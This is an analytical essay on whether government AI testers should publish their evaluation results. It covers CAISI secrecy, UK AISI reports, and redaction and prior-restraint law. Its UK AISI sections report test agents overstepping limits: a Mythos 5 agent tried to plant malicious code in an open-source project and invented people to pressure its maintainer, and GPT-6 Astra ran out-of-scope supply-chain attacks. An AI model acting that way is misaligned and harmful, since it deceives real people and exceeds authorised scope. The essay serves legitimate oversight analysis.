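Developers may also be willing to share unreleased models only if the centre keeps its findings secret. The framework is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing public report three weeks before launch has good reason not to take part, and the government would then learn nothing. On this view, a private warning to officials who can act on it is worth more than a public report on whatever companies are willing to show.

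Experts outside the government have accepted part of this case. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls the classified benchmarks one of the order's important steps. She also wants a balance between security, transparency and congressional oversight. Her colleague Theo Bearman notes that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators, who could help government testers keep up with new models.

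Most of these arguments are strong reasons to withhold the tasks, the transcripts and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a test took place, what kind of ability it measured, or whether the model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic had itself publicly described what Mythos could do. The argument about access does apply to the test's conclusion, since a company may fear a bad verdict more than a leaked task, but officials should present it as a concern about companies' willingness to cooperate.

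### What the critics would publish

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was the first to object. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, he asked that CAISI keep testing and that the administration "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also agreed that foreign theft of technology and attacks on American systems were real dangers, and praised the NSA's expertise.

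The GLM-5.2 report came three weeks later and was more of what Senator Budd had praised, but it didn't meet his wider request about CAISI's research in general. Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when sharing an assessment is appropriate. Under the order's text, the director decides which models are covered, and the agencies that run the process are responsible for the sharing. Budd's different reading shows how unclear the phrase "as appropriate" is.

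The secrecy grew in August, when the White House met its deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Drawing on an Axios report, *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) lists what the public would not learn: which companies the framework covers, the criteria for judging models, who the trusted partners are, and the reasoning behind any result. Juan Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually suspicious of regulation. He objects that a secret check defeats its own purpose, because people will suspect favouritism if the government clears a model and a grudge if it blocks one.

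He proposes targeted secrecy, in which the government would withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack and publish "relatively safe" material, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for evaluating it. This is sensible, but he goes slightly too far in finding no justification for keeping definitions secret, because a definition that included a passing score would invite the evasion described above. The government could avoid this by defining covered models in words. It could announce, for instance, that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the tasks and the passing score secret.

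Developers also have an interest in the definition, because a company can't refuse the label even though it can decline to hand over its model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, its policy on restricting models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they requested an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary". Agencies could use the same format for evaluations, with a public report on each model and an annex for cleared readers in Congress. The senators also argued that an unpredictable "black-box" process might drive customers towards Chinese models. Budd had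 also cited competition with China, the administration's own favourite argument, so both parties were now using it to argue against secrecy.

CAISI had already shown how to publish selectively. It wrote 30 malicious requests about hacking for the GLM-5.2 report and tried them with and without 30 publicly known bypasses. It published the number of requests, the kinds of activity they covered, the method and the results, but not the requests themselves. It disclosed less about biology, describing the questions only as "select sensitive biological queries". It printed in full the harmless prompt that had raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores.

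The table compares the positions. Neither Budd nor Londoño goes through the layers one by one, so some entries are inferred from their reasons.

| Layer | Order and framework (cyber only) | Budd | Londoño | CAISI's practice in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Public where possible | Public | Public |
| Score | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Public where possible | Not specified | Public |
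| Test design | Classified | Enough for other researchers to build on | Definitions and criteria public | Public in outline, with some questions withheld |
| Elicitation method | Classified | Not specified | Secret if it would help an attacker | Mostly public |
| Working details | Classified | Not specified, but he accepts the security concerns | Secret if they would help an attacker | Withheld |

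The two sides disagree mainly about the top three rows of the table and hardly at all about the bottom one. The critics have the better case on the top three, because CAISI released most of those layers in its reports on Chinese models without any reported harm. Outsiders still can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. Bearman's proposal would help if the government gave a few cleared evaluators the tasks and let them say publicly whether the tests were sound.

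### From September to November 2026

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued federal agencies over the unpublished framework, using the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Hale (2026) reported the lawsuit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, and the group reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

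Members of Congress asked questions but changed nothing. Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios is publicly known to have answered Budd. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up bills on AI oversight and transparency, just before a recess that would last through the midterm elections (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). One of the bills is the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set public reporting standards for developers on matters such as training data (ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). Such standards would be useful, but they would not require the government to publish its own test results. The Congressional Research Service mentions another bill that would require testing of some models before release. None of these bills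 is known to have become law.

The centre grew weaker. In the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November, two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre also had no permanent director, which left it badly placed to insist on publishing an awkward report. The administration had removed one director in April within days of hiring him, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Some people quoted in the story feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it money and prominence.

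The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is roughly right for reports on models but too broad for other work. In late November, the latest model report on the centre's own page was still the one on GLM-5.2. But on 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, on subjects where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They got about half the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the test data private.

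In October a private company used a test the government had helped to build and announced that leading models were answering risky chemistry questions. The centre has published no comparable finding since July. On 24 November it issued draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much more someone can do with a model than without it. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February. The draft covers methods and does not report on any particular model.

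## What the UK AI Security Institute publishes and withholds

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) kept publishing after American officials told its US counterpart, CAISI, to stop. Between April and December 2026, UK AISI released results on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including some models or versions that the public could not use. It also lists a joint assessment with CAISI from July, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

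### The publication policy and the agreements with developers

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it keeps the details of its methods confidential because people who knew them could manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

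This leaves UK AISI a lot of discretion. Withholding proprietary information protects developers and withholding national security information protects the government, but "sensitive" could cover almost anything, including embarrassing findings. The policy also doesn't commit UK AISI to publishing a report on every model it tests. And because UK AISI is part of a government department, ministers could presumably halt its reports as American officials halted CAISI's.

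Developers give UK AISI access voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. UK AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft. The terms on publication do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether any developer can review or delay a UK AISI report, as OpenAI can with private testers' reports under its 2025 contract wording.

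The dates suggest that UK AISI waits for a launch, though not always a public one, before it reports on a model it tested early. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November 2026, OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and UK AISI published its report on 1 December, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April for selected partners only, and UK AISI published the model's scores within two weeks, possibly with Anthropic's permission.

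### Mythos Preview on the cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by UK AISI, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and UK AISI expected a higher limit to raise the scores.

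In May a newer version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

UK AISI published counts, so readers can check whether chance could explain the rise from three successes to six. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The scores on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, and its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence.

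UK AISI also disclosed that the range in its April test had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The post includes no prompts, transcripts or attack code. It doesn't explain why, although the 2024 policy would cover them. In July UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the missing transcripts more important. Without them, readers have to trust that UK AISI checked whether the model achieved its three completions without cheating.

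Another team could repeat the test only approximately. A separate paper describes the range in more detail, and UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source. SpecterOps, the security company that helped design and build the ranges, also sells ready-made and custom ones for testing AI, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. But a score from a different network would not be directly comparable, and only Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview. Outsiders could more easily check GPT-5.5's result because the public can use that model. It finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

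### The unsanctioned actions of July 2026

On 28 July UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, explains what happened. UK AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs, and had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

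The published figures allow a rough comparison between models. Agents using Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, misbehaving in nine of 43 runs (21%). Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35 (3%). UK AISI found nothing similar in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

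UK AISI also disclosed its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the agents live. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain what use of the open internet was allowed. Readers need these details to judge whether the misbehaviour was due more to the models or to the test.

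Before publishing, UK AISI told GitHub about the incident, worked with it to remove what the agent had left there, and helped notify the users the agent had contacted. This was coordinated disclosure, in which UK AISI reported malicious activity by agents in its own test. Its post did not name the open-source project, which spares a volunteer some unwelcome attention and doesn't affect the conclusions. But with the project unnamed and the agent's material removed, outsiders have to rely on UK AISI's records.

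Nobody should replicate this test on the live internet, so a better check would be for someone else to read the transcripts. UK AISI said it intended to arrange an independent review by METR. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. In October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. UK AISI had its own reputation to protect. Willison (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

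### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September UK AISI published a test of much the same behaviour in a simulation, where agents could not reach real systems. The test used a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, UK AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. It then recorded whether the model attacked targets outside the scope of the test with a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

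Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each, though other totals are possible. If each model had 48 runs, the difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance.

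Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Readers who think the reply was too permissive can discount the 29.2% figure. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. UK AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

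Another team could build a similar simulation from this description and try it on the public version of Astra. But OpenAI's safeguards should block much of the behaviour in that version, so a low score would not contradict UK AISI's. To replicate the test properly, the team would need OpenAI to switch off the classifiers.

The table compares how much of each layer reached the public.

| Layer | Mythos Preview, April | Unsanctioned actions, August | GPT-6 Astra, September |
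|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help | Agents tried to deceive real people in order to finish a task | Attacks out-of-scope targets more often than earlier OpenAI models |
| Score | Completions and average steps | Number of actions and runs, with figures for two models | Percentage of runs for three models |
| Test design | Outline, with more in a separate paper | Outline, including the faults | Scenario, change of instructions and automated reply |
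| Elicitation method | Token budget and number of attempts | Open internet, classifiers off | Classifiers off, summary of failed attempts |
| Working details | None in the post | Account of the main actions, without the project's name | Stages of the attack in general terms |

### Pooled results and safeguard bypasses

When UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024, it did not name the five models it had tested, calling them red, purple, green, blue and yellow instead. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) notes that readers did not know which models these were, or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. A developer could not easily dispute such results. By November 2024 UK AISI was naming models in its published results, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested jointly with its American counterpart.

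The institute still pools some findings across companies, as in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. The time its testers needed to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. As with METR's pooled figures, customers cannot tell from these results which company's model is safer. A ranking would direct criminals to the weakest model, which is a security reason to leave out the names, but it would also embarrass that model's developer.

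Pooling works better for measuring trends. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Because UK AISI published each estimate, outsiders could see how much the earlier ones had underestimated the pace of progress.

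UK AISI works privately with developers on particular bypasses to help strengthen their safeguards, but it publishes some general findings about how bypasses work. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. By contrast, participants in the companies' biology bounties could not even disclose that they had found a bypass. UK AISI's practice shows that a tester can work closely with developers and still tell the public that strong safeguards can be bypassed.

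### Who has used the results

The clearest use so far followed a harder test, Zero Energy, which UK AISI reported on 1 December 2026. The test simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. UK AISI ran these tests without internet access.

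The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence body, immediately issued advice based on the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that his other recommendations included removing unnecessary internet access and fixing vulnerabilities within hours. Haigh also warned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The NCSC had helped review the range's security, so it is not a wholly independent user of the results.

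UK AISI's caveats help readers judge which parts of Haigh's advice the test supports. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router misconfiguration that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore good evidence about what a model can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether it can get in. Haigh's advice on internet access is sensible, but it deals mainly with the part of the attack that the models could skip.

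People outside government have used the results to check a developer's claims. Tom Quinn read the April report as leaving open whether Mythos was as threatening as Anthropic suggested. The research organisation Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find on the same question in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Such assessments would depend far more on the developer's own figures if government testers did not publish their results.

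### Voluntary access and softened reports

The reports of August and September were critical, even though a tester that needs developers' goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that, according to OpenAI, Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The launch announcement left out the outside findings of simulated supply-chain attacks, though the system card included them. Both sets of results could be accurate because they come from different tests, but anyone who read only the announcement would have missed an important exception.

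UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November, so UK AISI did not lose its access over the criticism. This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that any criticism ends access, but it is less reassuring about findings that would hurt a developer more. A high hacking score partly advertises a model's power, whereas a report that one company's safeguards were much weaker than its rivals' would only be bad news for that company. The pooled report omits that comparison. UK AISI's findings about particular safeguards often appear in the developers' system cards, where the developers control the wording. Outsiders also could not tell whether UK AISI's own drafts had been softened.

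### Whether the results advertise dangerous abilities

The opposite criticism is that criminals can learn from these reports which model to use and what it will cost. UK AISI reported that a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy typically cost $168. However, that figure is for a version with safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot buy, and OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the critical level for cyber risk. No attacker is publicly known to have chosen a model because of a UK AISI report, although such a choice would be hard to detect.

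Some of UK AISI's wording is more open to this criticism than its figures are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI's view that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This probably means that the test underestimated the models, since UK AISI had just called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". But it could mean that UK AISI was withholding something worse. A hint like that is of little use to defenders and may encourage an attacker to look further.

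Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach this level of hacking ability during 2027. Attackers will then be able to remove the safeguards themselves, and a published elicitation method will be more useful to them than it is now. Withholding code may also become less effective as models improve. In October, UK AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, and discussed what this would mean for controlled access. If agents can do this reliably, a paper that describes a dangerous tool but withholds its code may give away almost as much as the code would.

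## What the law allows to be redacted or suppressed

UK AISI decides which of its findings to publish. Developers are losing some of their discretion over what to publish, because three American states and the European Union have adopted rules under which the makers of the most capable models publish information about their models' dangers. All of these rules let developers cut parts of what they publish. Other laws, most of them older than modern AI, determine when a government or a company can stop others from publishing at all.

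### Redaction rules in three states and the EU

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the redacted information for five years. New York and Illinois later used the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's redaction rule almost word for word, and the Illinois rule is nearly identical.

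These grounds are narrower than those in OpenAI's publication clause, which lets the company refuse a text for any reason. A developer cannot redact something merely because it is embarrassing, or because it is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret. But the developer decides what qualifies. Neither law expressly gives officials a right to see the full version, and only the attorney general can sue over an improper redaction. In California the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The laws define a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

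New York nearly had a stronger rule. The version that passed in 2025 would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division the unredacted safety protocol on request, as *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains. The governor signed it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article), and the transparency rules in the replacement contain no such right. This was a loss because two state offices with a confidential copy could have checked whether a redaction was necessary, although the risk of leaks would have been somewhat greater.

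Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report itself, but the developer may make the same redactions. The act exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, although it gives them no clear way to obtain one.

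Unlike ordinary readers, the Illinois auditor sees the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act. It must report on compliance with the whole section, including the redaction rule, so it has to judge whether the developer's redactions were necessary and properly described, as METR did for Anthropic by invitation. The developer could redact the auditor's judgement too, but it would have to explain why.

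The EU's equivalent is the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports, with high-level descriptions of their risk assessment results (AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). They have to publish these only as far as doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale dangers from such models. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than trade secrets. The EU's AI Office still receives the full report unless a national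 security law forbids it.

| | California and New York | Illinois audit report | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Must it explain cuts? | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut permits | Yes, with the same limit | No |
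| Who may see the full text | No outsider has a stated right | The auditor who wrote it | The AI Office |
| How long the developer keeps it | Five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | At least ten years for technical documentation |

The ten-year period comes from the code's separate Transparency chapter, which *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act) summarises. Under Illinois law, a developer that released a model in March 2028 and withdrew it in March 2030 would have to keep the full audit report until March 2035. The stored report would help investigators after an accident. But none of the state laws requires the developer to make a cryptographic commitment when it publishes, so nobody could be certain that the stored copy was the original.

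### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose an outside auditor finds that people with no hacking experience can take over a copy of a hospital's network with a certain model's help. The auditor's report includes the conclusion, the success rate, the test design and the scripts the model wrote.

In all three states, the developer might not have to publish any of this. The duty to publish test results covers only "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help from a model counts only if it is for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Someone who attacks a hospital with a model's help is supervising the attack, so a finding that the model can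 give such help falls outside the definition, however many patients might die. A developer may promise in its safety framework to test for this kind of help, and the state can fine a large developer that breaks such a promise, but the law does not require developers to make one.

If the model had attacked the network on its own and the possible harm was great enough, a large developer would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it released the model. It would also have to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it would not have to reproduce what they wrote. It could clearly redact the scripts to protect public safety, and probably some of the test design. The cybersecurity ground for redaction would not help much, because it protects the developer's systems, not the hospital's. Redacting the success rate would be much harder to defend.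 The developer might call it a trade secret, but companies advertise scores like this when they are good, which weakens that claim.

The law requires only a summary, however, so the developer may not need to redact anything. If it writes that outside testing "found increased cyber capability", it has omitted the success rate rather than redacted it, so the duty to explain redactions does not apply. The main constraint is then the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

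The Illinois audit might not fill this gap, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and does not have to test the model. The hospital finding would belong in the audit report if, for example, the developer had promised to run such a test and then skipped it.

The EU code covers this case best. Its list of risks that signatories must assess includes help with large-scale cyberattacks, whether or not a person directs them. If the developer had relied on the auditor's test in its assessment, the AI Office would see the finding in the full model report, but the public might get only a sentence about it.

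### Whether the auditor may speak

An auditor that disagreed with the developer's redactions would have little freedom to say so. The Illinois act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on their auditors, restrict note-taking and copying, and make them read documents on the premises, and it gives auditors no right to publish anything. California and New York don't require an audit, and their laws leave outside testers bound by whatever terms they have negotiated.

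The EU code also expects outside evaluators to follow strict confidentiality protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025). However, the code asks developers to include or link to the evaluators' own reports, and to let evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Of the four, the code comes closest to protecting an evaluator's right to publish, but a contract like OpenAI's from 2025 would largely cancel that protection.

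California and Illinois override non-disclosure agreements for some employees. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a breach of the state's act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company and, in Illinois, the emergency management agency, but the laws do not protect them if they tell the public. The hospital finding would again fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so the laws would protect a report of it only if the developer had also broken the law.

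Outside testers probably don't get even this protection. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. That makes it hard to argue that the laws cover a tester employed by, say, METR, even though they refer to "an employee" without saying whose. Federal law gives outsiders a narrower protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, no one is liable under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

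The EU's whistleblower directive gives outsiders more protection. It also covers contractors and their staff, and nobody can sign these rights away. In some cases it protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time. The AI Act extends the directive to cover breaches of the act itself. This would help an auditor who found that a developer had hidden a result from the AI Office, but not one who just thought the public should know about a result the developer had properly reported.

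The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors at the six technology companies that signed it. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives nobody a right to see the auditors' findings, and it contains no publicly known promise to publish them. Public access to the findings therefore depends on each company's agreement with its assessors. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce keeps results about internal-only models private.

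### Prior restraint and the H-bomb article

A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed rare exceptions, such as blocking publication of troop ships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers commonly treat his phrase as the test a government must meet.

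Only one well-known case closely resembles the problem of a dangerous technical finding. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had drawn on unclassified sources and interviews. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy, and the government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen, and allows courts to forbid its disclosure.

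The judge, Robert Warren, granted the injunction. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. He also saw no plausible reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would curtail the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

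The injunction lasted about six months. While an appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

Warren found that the case met Stewart's test, but showing that publication might help a country build a bomb faster falls far short of showing that it will surely cause immediate damage. The best reading of his decision is that he accepted a lower probability of harm because the possible harm was so enormous. A future judge might reason similarly about a pathogen. The government would have a much weaker case for suppressing most findings about AI models, and it has no AI law resembling the Atomic Energy Act.

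In the hospital example, the test would protect the conclusion and the success rate almost completely. Neither would cause immediate and irreparable damage, and voters and legislators need both to debate the risk. But if the scripts exploited an unpatched flaw in equipment that thousands of hospitals used, the government could argue that attacks would begin within hours of publication.

Attack code also gets less protection because a computer can run it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program to unlock DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but said the government may regulate what the code does. A safeguard bypass is often written in ordinary English that anyone can read, but its purpose is to make a machine do something. A court could treat it like code or like ordinary speech, and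 no American court is known to have decided which.

English law makes it easier to stop publication than American law does. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge can usually block publication before a trial if the claimant will probably win. A private company can meet that test with an ordinary claim for breach of confidence, as Volkswagen did in 2013 when it stopped the Birmingham researchers from publishing their paper on car keys. In 1999, by contrast, a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, even though Ford had evidence that they contained trade secrets. Not every American court would agree, but a researcher with no contract is generally much safer in the United States.

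### Contracts and security clearances

The protection is far weaker for people who have agreed to keep quiet. The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised when he joined the agency to submit any writing about it for approval. He then published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book revealed nothing classified. The Supreme Court still made Snepp give up all his profits and submit future manuscripts for review. It treated his conduct mainly as a breach of trust, while three dissenting justices saw a serious prior restraint.

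However, an appeals court limited CIA review in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), holding that the agency could delete only classified information it had not already officially disclosed and should normally reply within 30 days. OpenAI's published 2025 wording contains neither kind of limit, so on paper a former CIA officer has clearer rights against the agency than an outside tester has against OpenAI.

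The First Amendment gives testers little protection against a private company because it restrains governments. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not excuse newspapers from liability for breaking a promise of confidentiality to a source. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that conceal crimes or serious dangers to the public, but a tester could not easily predict whether a court would do so.

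A security clearance also limits what people can publish. Those who receive one, including contractors' employees, sign a non-disclosure agreement that usually binds them for life. Outside evaluators cleared to check the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 would therefore need permission to publish much of what they learned. Before signing, they would have to negotiate the right to publish an unclassified verdict.

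Contracts and clearances bind only the people who agree to them. If somebody leaked the Amazon report on Fable 5 to a newspaper that played no part in the leak, the government could stop publication only by meeting the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case.

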